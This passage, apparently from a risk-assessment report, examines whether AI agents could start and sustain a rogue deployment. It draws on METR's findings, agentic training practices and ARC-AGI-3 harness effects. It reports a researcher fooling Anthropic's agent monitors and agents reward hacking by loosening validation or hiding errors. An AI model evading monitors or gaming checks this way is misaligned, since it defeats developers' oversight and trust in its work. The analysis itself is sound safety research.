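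Companies are trying to respond faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems have no single off switch because they run on many computers, and that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI overhauled its response after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

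Automation would raise the removal rate and shorten the delay, but an automatic response would be easier to practise for than a human one. It reacts to what its designers expected, so in that respect it is another fixed obstacle. Companies could get the advantages of both by letting an automatic system act first and having people change the defences afterwards.

### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it running

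The most direct evidence on current agents comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. The report assesses the risk of a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

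METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, mainly where progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary, which are the abilities an agent needs most once people respond.

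METR's judgement is the best available support for the strong form of the argument, and it draws the same distinction as the race model, between starting and lasting. But it is about a company that is already investigating or has made the shutdown a high priority, so somebody must first have noticed that something is wrong. It also concerns deployments inside AI companies, where the staff control the computers, so it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to copies scattered across machines whose owners aren't looking.

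METR's reassurance, too, rests partly on monitoring. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because they do their difficult thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read. Monitors would have caught the researcher's plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. An assessor who cites METR's conclusion to argue that models are safe purely because they lack the ability to cause harm is therefore relying on monitoring as well.

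The judgement also comes from a study of the models that companies had in February and March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

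## Whether agentic training already contains the obstacles

METR found agents strongest on software projects where progress is easy to check, and weaker where they had to model an adversary. Work that a program can check is also the easiest to train agents on, so this pattern may partly reflect how much practice they have had with each kind of task. A system can get past obstacles without fluid intelligence if it has practised on similar ones, so an assessor needs to know what its training covered and how far the resulting skill generalises.

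### From a failed attempt to a practised response

Language models first learn by predicting text, which includes many accounts of things going wrong and how people fixed them. Agentic reinforcement learning comes later. The model acts in real or simulated software environments and receives a reward for completing tasks. Each round has five steps:

1. A developer prepares an environment, usually a sealed-off computer (a sandbox) containing files, tools and a task.
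2. The model attempts the task several times from the same starting point.
3. An automatic check, such as a set of software tests, judges each attempt.
4. The verdict becomes a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common way to do the last step. The algorithm gives each attempt i an "advantage",

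A_i = R_i − mean(R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward and the mean covers all attempts at the same task. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose the task is to repair a program that won't start because a software package is missing. In most early attempts, the model runs the same command again or changes something irrelevant. In a few, it reads the error message, installs a compatible copy of the package and finishes the repair. Only those few attempts pass the tests, so the training update makes everything the model did in them more likely, including reading the error message. After hundreds of tasks with different missing components, the model responds this way nearly every time. It is then using a practised skill when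 it handles a missing package, even if its plan didn't anticipate the problem.

A simplified model shows why this can take a long time to start. Suppose the model has only two possible responses, a good one with probability p and a useless one, and a single adjustable number controls the odds between them. On average, the training algorithm changes that number in proportion to p(1 − p). A small change in the number then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at a rate proportional to

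p²(1 − p)².

This rate is about 0.0001 when p is 1% and 0.0625 when p is 50%, more than 600 times as high. A response that the model hardly ever produces may therefore never become common. One way developers address this is to give the model examples before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek's early examples only had to make the model produce the desired behaviour occasionally, because reinforcement could then make it more frequent.

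DeepSeek also discarded any synthetic task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing this filter, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time has about a 10% chance. Training of this kind mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. It leaves out obstacles that require something the model would never try, at least until a better model can sometimes overcome them.

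### How broad training has become

AI agents now generate many of the environments in which other agents train. To make what it calls general tasks, DeepSeek gives an agent a category, such as planning a trip. The agent collects data from the internet, writes tools for searching it, and then writes a task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. It makes the task harder in stages and adds tools if the existing ones aren't enough. DeepSeek made 1,827 environments this way, containing 4,417 tasks. In one task, an agent has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the spending limit on the second day depends on the price of the hotel.

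For coding tasks, DeepSeek started with millions of pairs of reported problems and repairs on GitHub. It filtered these pairs and had an agent rebuild the software so that new repairs could be tested. DeepSeek used about 85,000 agent tasks in all, including 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 web search tasks and 5,908 tasks that involve calculating with code.

*Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also describes training in a mix of real and synthetic environments. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the team collected descriptions of real and invented tools, generated agents and tasks that would use them, and then produced successful attempts in simulated environments for the model to imitate. The team also trained the model with reinforcement learning.

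The reported numbers grew in 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, lists 150,000 search tasks, 50,000 general tasks and 30,000 coding tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns existing software projects into sandboxes with tests. The system has produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages, according to gmagazine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives no total, but describes a cluster that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes to train the model in *Kimi K3* (2026), according to the blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

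These figures count different things, and a large figure doesn't necessarily mean the problems are varied. Fifty-one million sandboxes could hold 51 million different problems, or a few thousand problems, each repeated many thousands of times. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training steps that each use 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts. Coding makes up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4%, and following information in long texts and similar work 3%. A model trained this way has far more practice with broken software than with a supplier who has become suspicious of the model.

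The developers of the leading closed models publish few comparable figures. Someone assessing one of these models can assume its training was broad, but would have to ask the developer what it contained.

### Accidents, refusals and deliberate surprises

Agents encounter many obstacles in training simply because they are using software. DeepSeek's agents worked with real search services and coding tools, which sometimes return errors. Xiaomi built local imitations of professional software that reproduce its error responses as well as its normal output. An agent that asks for a missing file or enters a command incorrectly in training gets much the same message as it would in real use.

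Developers also remove many accidents from training, because accidents can spoil the reward. If a sandbox crashes during a good attempt, the attempt fails and the update discourages the good actions in it. Gmagazine reports that in an audit of KAT-Coder's training, about 16% of attempts failed because of the sandbox rather than the model. To avoid such failures, Xiaomi runs the tests for its coding tasks eight times and screens out unstable ones, and it keeps its general environments off the network so that delays and service limits can't interfere. DeepSeek's setup agent installs the packages a program needs before training starts, so the model may meet a missing package less often in training than programmers do at work. No one removes these problems in real offices, and some everyday trouble there may be less familiar to agents than one would expect.

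Refusals enter training for a different reason. Xiaomi's coding agents had sometimes looked up a published fix instead of working one out, so the company cut the coding sandboxes off from outside sources and told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions. An agent that tries to download something is now refused and, as long as the barrier has no gaps, can earn its reward only by writing the fix itself.

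To find the gaps, Xiaomi had a separate "hack agent" probe the environments. It found many ways to cheat that the company had not seen in training, and it found more after each clean-up until it could no longer find any. During training, a grader cancelled the reward for attempts that it confirmed as cheating, which stayed below 2% of all attempts. This figure doesn't include any cheating that the grader missed, which would still have earned a reward.

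How an agent learns to respond to obstacles depends on what is checked during training. Models that Xiaomi trained without a grader that compared solutions increasingly used workarounds to pass the tests, such as loosening validation rules or hiding errors. Models trained with the grader tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. Xiaomi's general tasks also include checks for unintended changes to unrelated files. Without checks like these, a model could learn to get past obstacles by overstepping its instructions. This matters most on impossible tasks, where no permitted solution exists.

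Developers deliberately put some surprises into training. Xiaomi built a set of small harnesses from interchangeable parts so that its models could not rely on one set of tools. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) generates environments from mechanisms that its researchers have already solved, but the agent doesn't know how they work and has to find out by probing. Such an environment is closer to an unanticipated obstacle than the Hangzhou trip. The trip is difficult, but the agent knows all its conditions from the start, so a thorough search is enough and nothing forces the agent to change its plan.

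### What carries over to new environments

A model that has practised on many obstacles may have learned specific fixes, such as which package to install after a particular error. It may also have learned a general habit of diagnosing problems and trying alternatives. Specific fixes work only on obstacles much like those in training, but the habit could also work on obstacles that developers did not anticipate.

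*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the habit to develop. It describes an agent as a policy π, which chooses actions based on what the agent observes and on its internal state, together with an update rule L, which revises that state as the agent gains experience. Training then looks for the π and L that maximise

E[ return of (π, L) in environment E ],

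where the average is over environments drawn from a distribution p(E). In a single unchanging environment, a fixed policy can be enough. If the environments differ in ways the agent can't see at the start, it also needs a good update rule, because it has to learn about each environment while working in it. But the formula rewards only average performance over p(E). It gives no assurance about an environment that p(E) leaves out, which is the kind that the defenders of the inability argument have in mind.

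Researchers can test whether a skill carries over by training a model in some environments and testing it in others. The result depends heavily on how different the test environments are from the training ones. Xiaomi tested its coding agents in three harnesses kept out of training. *SEED* (2026) tested a small model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, on familiar kinds of chores in rooms that were not in its training. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) moved agents between quite different environments, including BabyAI, where an agent follows simple instructions in a grid of rooms, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows some of the results, including one from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* on a planning benchmark unrelated to its training environments. The scores use different scales, so only the direction and rough size of each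 change are comparable.

| What was new in the test | Source | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | *MiMo-V2.6* | About 50% | 66% |
| The rooms | *SEED* | 8.2% | 70.9% |
| The tools and type of planning | *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* | 0.700 | 0.794 |
| Almost everything (BabyAI to WebShop) | *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* | 28.59 | 10.25 |

The ALFWorld result is for standard reinforcement learning. The researchers' own method scored higher, at 86.2%, although it did slightly worse on one of the six kinds of chore. Xiaomi's result is harder to interpret, because the agents may just have become better programmers. But the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses also narrowed, which suggests that some of what the agents learned doesn't depend on the harness.

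The fall on WebShop is the clearest evidence that more training does not always help. It occurred in models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and training on BabyAI lowered their scores on other environments by an average of 3.23 points. Most other combinations in the study improved performance in unfamiliar environments, though by less than in the environments used for training. A plausible explanation for the fall is that a habit that works in a grid of rooms can work badly in a shop. If so, narrow training could make an agent worse at an unfamiliar step than it was before.

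*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* measured more directly how gains shrink as environments become less like those used in training. It tested a trained agent on 11 families of environments. Scores rose by an average of 0.56 on held-out environments from the training families, and by 0.63 on new families that posed similar optimisation problems. They rose by only 0.24 on families that changed the structure of the decision and 0.16 on those that restricted the agent's probing. The agent improved in every group, so it had done more than memorise answers, but its gains were less than half as large when the new problem differed in kind.

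The same agent also improved by 2.84 points on tests of general tool use. In five runs of a simulated shop, it avoided bankruptcy every time and achieved 3.4 times the untrained model's average result. Five runs are too few to tell how large the improvement is, but running a shop takes much longer than the problems it trained on.

The weak gains when probing was restricted are important for loss of control. Learning to get past obstacles by probing suits an agent to places where failures have no consequences. That skill would help much less against an identity check that locks the account after three failures.

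DeepSeek's experiment suggests that the variety of environments can matter more than the amount of training in familiar ones. The company took a model that had only learned from examples and applied reinforcement learning using only its synthetic general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not in its training, while a version with reinforcement learning only in coding and search did not. Xiaomi, however, wrote in its MiMo-V2-Flash report that large-scale training on coding tasks also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The two companies used different models and benchmarks, and each was reporting on its own product, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

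### The dispute over training skills one by one

Optimists about environment training think that training agents in enough varied environments will make most real-world situations familiar to them. On this view, very few practical obstacles are new in every respect. A new login page still has a form, an error message and a way to ask for help, and an agent that has dealt with thousands of other pages can recombine what it knows. Developers can also see where agents fail and add environments for those failures to the next round of training, so a gap in one model's training may last only until the next model comes out.

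Others see the demand for these environments as evidence that models lack a general ability to learn. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in late 2025 that companies were paying for environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might use before starting a job. He reasoned that much of this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn, because a model can work on a problem for a long time and find out only at the end whether it succeeded. If it did, training reinforces everything it did along the way, including its wrong turns.

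Developers have responded to the problem Karpathy described but haven't solved it. Xiaomi's method withholds the reward for a successful attempt from any malformed tool commands in it, and gives more credit to better solutions than to ones that barely pass. These corrections still need a grader that can recognise a bad step.

A related view, the "hungry for domain data" hypothesis, is that models gain ability mainly from relevant training data. If so, they will improve fastest in fields where developers can simulate the work and check the results automatically, and other fields will lag until someone produces data for them. DeepSeek's methods seem to fit this. For DeepSeek-V4, the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them, each in its own area. But it chose this method partly to avoid the loss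 of performance that often comes from training on everything together. The method may be a convenient way to organise the work rather than a sign that models can't learn more generally.

The chess study by Pleiss and colleagues offers some support for the sceptics. Play improved with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the improvement slowed most in positions unlike any in ordinary games. Without extended reasoning, the models' moves in those positions were no better than random legal moves. However, the models had to name one move from a description and got no feedback on it, so the study can't show how well they would have done if they could try moves and learn from the results.

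Needing practice doesn't by itself show that a learner lacks general intelligence, since surgeons and pilots practise too. Chollet proposes judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and by that measure current models still look poor compared with people. Anyone predicting when AI will match human workers therefore has good reason to take the sceptics seriously.

But the inability argument could fail even if the sceptics are entirely right. Coding, tool use and cybersecurity are among the fields with the most training environments, and an AI system trying to replicate would draw on all of them. If the obstacles on the easiest route to loss of control are mostly ordinary software problems, training one skill at a time may be enough to prepare a system for them. The optimists' view doesn't prove that agents are dangerous, because a route can also depend on overcoming obstacles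 that training covers badly.

### What is hard to put into training

Agentic training tends to leave out slow consequences. Developers want environments that they can reset, and Xiaomi restores each of its general-task sandboxes to a fixed starting state, so an agent never has to deal with problems it caused in an earlier attempt. Some consequences take months to appear, such as the closure of an account over an unpaid bill, and few developers can wait that long for a reward. They can simulate the passage of time, as the test with the simulated shop does, but the simulation includes only the consequences its designers thought of. Xiaomi also lowers the reward for successful attempts that are much longer than other successful attempts at the same task. This saves computing power, but it may discourage the patience an agent needs to stay in operation.

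Moonshot's training for Kimi K3 preserves sandbox state during very long attempts, so agents can now practise on longer projects. The published summary doesn't show that any agent has to deal with the results of its own mistakes weeks later.

Training may never include a rare obstacle. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 training steps of about 25,000 attempts each, or roughly 750,000 attempts in total. An obstacle that occurs by chance in one attempt out of a million has only about a 53% chance of appearing at all in that many attempts. A single appearance would also teach the model very little. If the one attempt that meets the obstacle fails while the other 15 in its group succeed, the update discourages whatever the agent did but doesn't indicate what would have worked. Developers can deliberately include rare obstacles more often, but only those that they or their AI systems think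 of.

Opponents are even harder to simulate. A program that imitates accounting software won't notice that an agent is behaving strangely, call a colleague or change the rules. Reinforcement learning can produce strong play in games, where a program can play both sides millions of times and the winner is obvious, although OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned this way and still had weaknesses. Human defenders are much harder to simulate than game opponents because they can investigate for weeks, consult other organisations and cut off resources that the agent never knew they controlled.

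Xiaomi's efforts to stop cheating include a slow kind of opposition to its agents. The company checks what the agents do throughout training and closes the loopholes they find, so the environment changes in response to their behaviour. An agent isn't rewarded within a single attempt for predicting the next change, so this is unlikely to teach it to model its opponents. Over many rounds, though, training could favour shortcuts that auditors don't recognise, which would be more worrying.

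These gaps match the conditions under which the inability argument is most convincing, but developers may close them. A developer who wanted an agent to negotiate with hostile suppliers or defend a network against live attackers would have good commercial reasons to build training environments that include opponents.

### What to ask a developer

An assessor can ask the developer the following questions about each step of the easiest route to loss of control.

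- **Does training include obstacles like the ones at this step, and how often?** A total number of tasks or sandboxes doesn't answer this. Half a million coding tasks may include no identity checks.
- **Which kinds of environment did you keep out of training, and how did the model do in each?** *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical blog post, separates scores on tasks close to training from scores on benchmarks the model never trained on, and points out that the former are easy to inflate. Averages aren't enough either, because a large gain in one environment can hide a loss in another.
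- **What happens to the reward when an agent gets past an obstacle by exceeding its instructions?** The developer should be able to say how the check detects this and how often people have found cases that it missed.
- **What did you remove from the environments as a fault?** If crashes, delays and service limits are missing from training, the model's results in training may overstate how well it copes with them elsewhere.
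- **How many failures can an agent afford in training?** A model that has always been free to try again may do worse where a failed attempt raises an alarm.
- **Has the model trained against anyone who changes their response during an attempt?** If so, the assessor should ask whether the opponent was a person, another model or a fixed program.
- **What is the longest delay in training between an action and its consequences?** This gives some idea of whether the model has practised anything like staying in operation for months.
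- **If you built environments for the missing obstacles, how quickly would the model learn to get past them?** Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even after fine-tuning, so the developer should answer this with an experiment.

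## What abstraction scores measure and how far they depend on the test setup

A developer who can't say what a model has practised can usually still report its scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests, where practice is supposed to help very little. The best AI score on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% by September. Both the models and the software around them had improved a lot, and a score means little unless the reader knows what the solver had to do and what help it had.

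### From coloured grids to games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of separate puzzles on grids of coloured squares, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The solver typically sees three examples, each with an input grid and its output grid. It must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and it gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule. A solver should need only concepts that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects, simple shapes and counting.

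Here is an invented puzzle of this kind. R is red, B is blue, G is grey and a dot is an empty square.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
R . B     . . .      R . B     . . .      R . B
. . .     . . .      . . .     R . .      B . .
. . .  →  . . .      G . .  →  G . .      . . G  →  ?
. . .     R . B      . . .     . . B      . . .
```

In the first example, everything drops to the bottom. In the second, the grey square stays in place and the red one lands on top of it. So red and blue squares fall until something stops them, and grey squares don't fall. Neither example has two falling squares in the same column, so the solver has to infer that they stack. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are `. . .`, `. . B`, `R . G` and `B . .`.

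ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but a puzzle may require applying several rules in sequence or contain shapes that act as symbols. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

A system can do well on these puzzles with almost none of the abilities an agent needs. Chollet and colleagues report that a network with only 7 million parameters reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7% in tests by ARC Prize. The small network scored higher even though it could not have written an email and Claude could write software. The two results may come from different sets of puzzles.

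ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid, has up to five keys and an undo key, and can click on cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), and 110 private games. The foundation uses half of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

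In the public game cd82, the player has a container and some paint, and a pattern appears in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to discover what these keys do, that the pattern is a target to copy, and that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes. The agent whose login failed on Tuesday had an easier problem in one respect, because it did not have to work out its goal.

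### How extra actions cut the score

The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Ten people tried each game for the first time, and the baseline is roughly the median among those who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the score for the game is

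E = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15,

and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The final result is the average over all games.

The table applies this rule to an invented game with a human baseline of 20 actions on every level.

| What the agent does | Actions per completed level | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Completes all five levels | 20 | 100% |
| Completes all five levels | 40 | 25% |
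| Completes all five levels | 60 | 11% |
| Completes all five levels | 100 | 4% |
| Completes three levels, then gets stuck | 20 | 40% |

The agent that gets stuck scores higher than the one that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as a person. This ranking makes sense under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency. Someone assessing loss of control might well reverse it, because the slower agent got past every obstacle.

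To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. An agent that would have succeeded with six times the baseline scores zero on that level and never reaches the next. Official scores close to zero therefore can't distinguish slow agents from agents that would never have solved the level.

The scoring system counts only moves in the game as actions, so thinking carries no penalty. One test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. An agent that had to fund itself would have to cover that difference.

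### What went wrong in 160 runs

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four leading models that the ARC Prize Foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined why models scored so low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The foundation took 160 of the two models' runs on the public games, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and then had a person check the findings.

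The most common error was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. By its fourth move in cd82, Opus had identified the key that rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen the paint pour. It never used the two together to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation and wasted its moves testing that idea. Chollet's altered question misleads models in the same way.

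Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't stop it from finishing that level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, sometimes including the right one, but rarely committed to any of them.

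ARC Prize expects agents to fail in the same ways on unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools. That is plausible, particularly for the third error, since a step in a real task can also appear to work for the wrong reason. But the analysis included no websites or forms, and those have labels that show what the buttons do. The account of GPT-5.5's reasoning also comes from a special mode that prompted the model to explain itself, not from the runs behind its official score. The test setup may also have caused some of the confusion.

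### The same model with a better memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes the low scores to the official harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

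OpenAI changed both settings for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the reasoning and using compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol's official score of 7.8% came from the harder semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% exaggerates the effect of the settings.

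OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better result, but it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so the higher figure probably better reflects how the model performs in ordinary use. OpenAI also estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

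The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI launched the model in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost less to produce.

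The table compares these results with some others in which the model stayed the same and the setup changed.

| Model and test | Plainer setup | Richer setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra with reasoning effort set to none, semi-private games | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a variant of the game TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
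| Claude Opus 4.6, the game BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% |

Astra scored far higher with the better memory and no reasoning effort than with only its own notes and maximum effort. Scores on the Standard harness apparently depended on how well Astra could write notes to itself as well as how well it could learn a game.

The Claude rows show that a harness can help enormously with one game and not at all with another. Researchers at Duke University built that harness, which let the model run programs to search its own history. Gemini's richer setup repeatedly checked and revised the answers, which raised the cost of each puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Memory and tools don't guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of the OpenClaw harness with both scored only 5.2% on the public games.

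### Which harness is fair

In April the foundation held that official scores should come from models given the same short prompt and no special harnesses or tools. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific help, and that a harness can contain its designer's intelligence instead of the model's. To illustrate this, the foundation built a harness with as much human knowledge of the games as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public set.

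The Provider Adapter is harder to dismiss in this way, because keeping a model's reasoning helps with almost any long task and gives it no strategy for the games. After Astra's launch, ARC Prize said that the Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation now reports results from both, though it still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness.

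Much of the news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement in a few months. Some researchers object that rival developers can't use the adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, but The Next Web says the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. Those features are part of OpenAI's own service, though, so the objection has some force when the scores are used to rank companies.

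It is much weaker in a risk assessment. Operators choose the harness an agent runs in, and they will generally choose one that works well. Anyone who claims a model can't adapt has to show that it fails in the best harness available, even if the developer hasn't thought of that harness. The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2%, cleared every level.

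Other companies' models have since caught up with Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. These figures may not be directly comparable, because they may come from different harnesses.

Some models released in the same weeks still scored close to zero, including Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%. Inkling had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at that benchmark's static puzzles doesn't ensure skill at ARC-AGI-3's games. ARC-AGI-3 can now support an inability argument only for models like these, and Sol's results are a reason to check the harness used to test them before making one.

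### What the games leave out

The designers removed language, numbers and cultural symbols from the games, so a player can't read an error message, search the internet or remember how someone else solved the problem. An agent trying to fix a broken server can do all three, so a low score on the games may understate how well it can handle that kind of obstacle.

Other omissions make the games easier than a loss-of-control scenario. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing changes while the player thinks. The player can often undo a move. Mistakes lead to extra actions or a restart, but they don't alert anyone who could permanently shut the player down. People who completed a game typically took about eight minutes, so the games can't show whether an agent could keep something running for months.

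Some games contain opponents, such as tu93, in which the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. But the patrols follow fixed rules, so a player who works out the rules can predict them. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness that let it run its own code, the model wrote one program to predict the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. A security team that had noticed an intruder, by contrast, would change its route. A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model has overcome the weaknesses METR found in how models deal with adversaries.

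The games also demand things that an escaping system might never need. The player has to guess the goal, while a system trying to stay in operation would already have one. The player also has to learn something entirely new and learn it quickly, but dealing with a full disk on an unmonitored computer requires neither.

Even within the games, practised skill can partly substitute for insight. The first milestone prize in the foundation's 2026 competition went to a small language model that treats each game as a programming exercise. According to ARC Prize, it turns the game into variables, runs code, takes an action, checks the result and repeats. The model is applying a familiar method to a game it hasn't seen before.

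ARC Prize likewise says that the games in its own test have a narrow format and don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not regard Astra as AGI. However, it had wrongly thought that AI systems might learn to complete the games but would still need many more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

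### When models know the format

Gemini's unprompted use of the colour code for the older puzzles suggests that its training included a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think this is a new kind of overfitting. A model can do well on the secret puzzles without having seen them if it has practised on enough similar ones. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions automatically, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that little in the secret set would be new to the model.

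The colour code is good evidence of familiarity but doesn't show how much that familiarity helped. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether any developer intended it. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 could therefore reflect better reasoning, a lot of practice, or both.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this by making the private games harder than the public ones and quite different from them. They also rightly don't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software company Agno, describes giving a small Gemini model the notes that a stronger model had made while playing, after which the small model's score on the public games rose from 37.33 to 96.42. This is a vendor's result, but it shows that a high score can mean little once a player has been told about the game.

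Developers could also train models on large numbers of invented games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders would struggle to find out. The colour code concerns only the older puzzles, so it doesn't show that this happened with Astra. The private games also differ more from the public ones than the secret puzzles in earlier versions differed from their public counterparts, so practice should carry over less well. But developers have more opportunity to prepare for the format the longer it is public.

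If a high score comes from practice, it is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence, but it doesn't show that the model can't adapt. Anyone who attributes Astra's 99.9% to practice and argues that it can't adapt would still need to show it failing a test in a format that no developer had prepared for.

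## Testing agents against obstacles they were not told about

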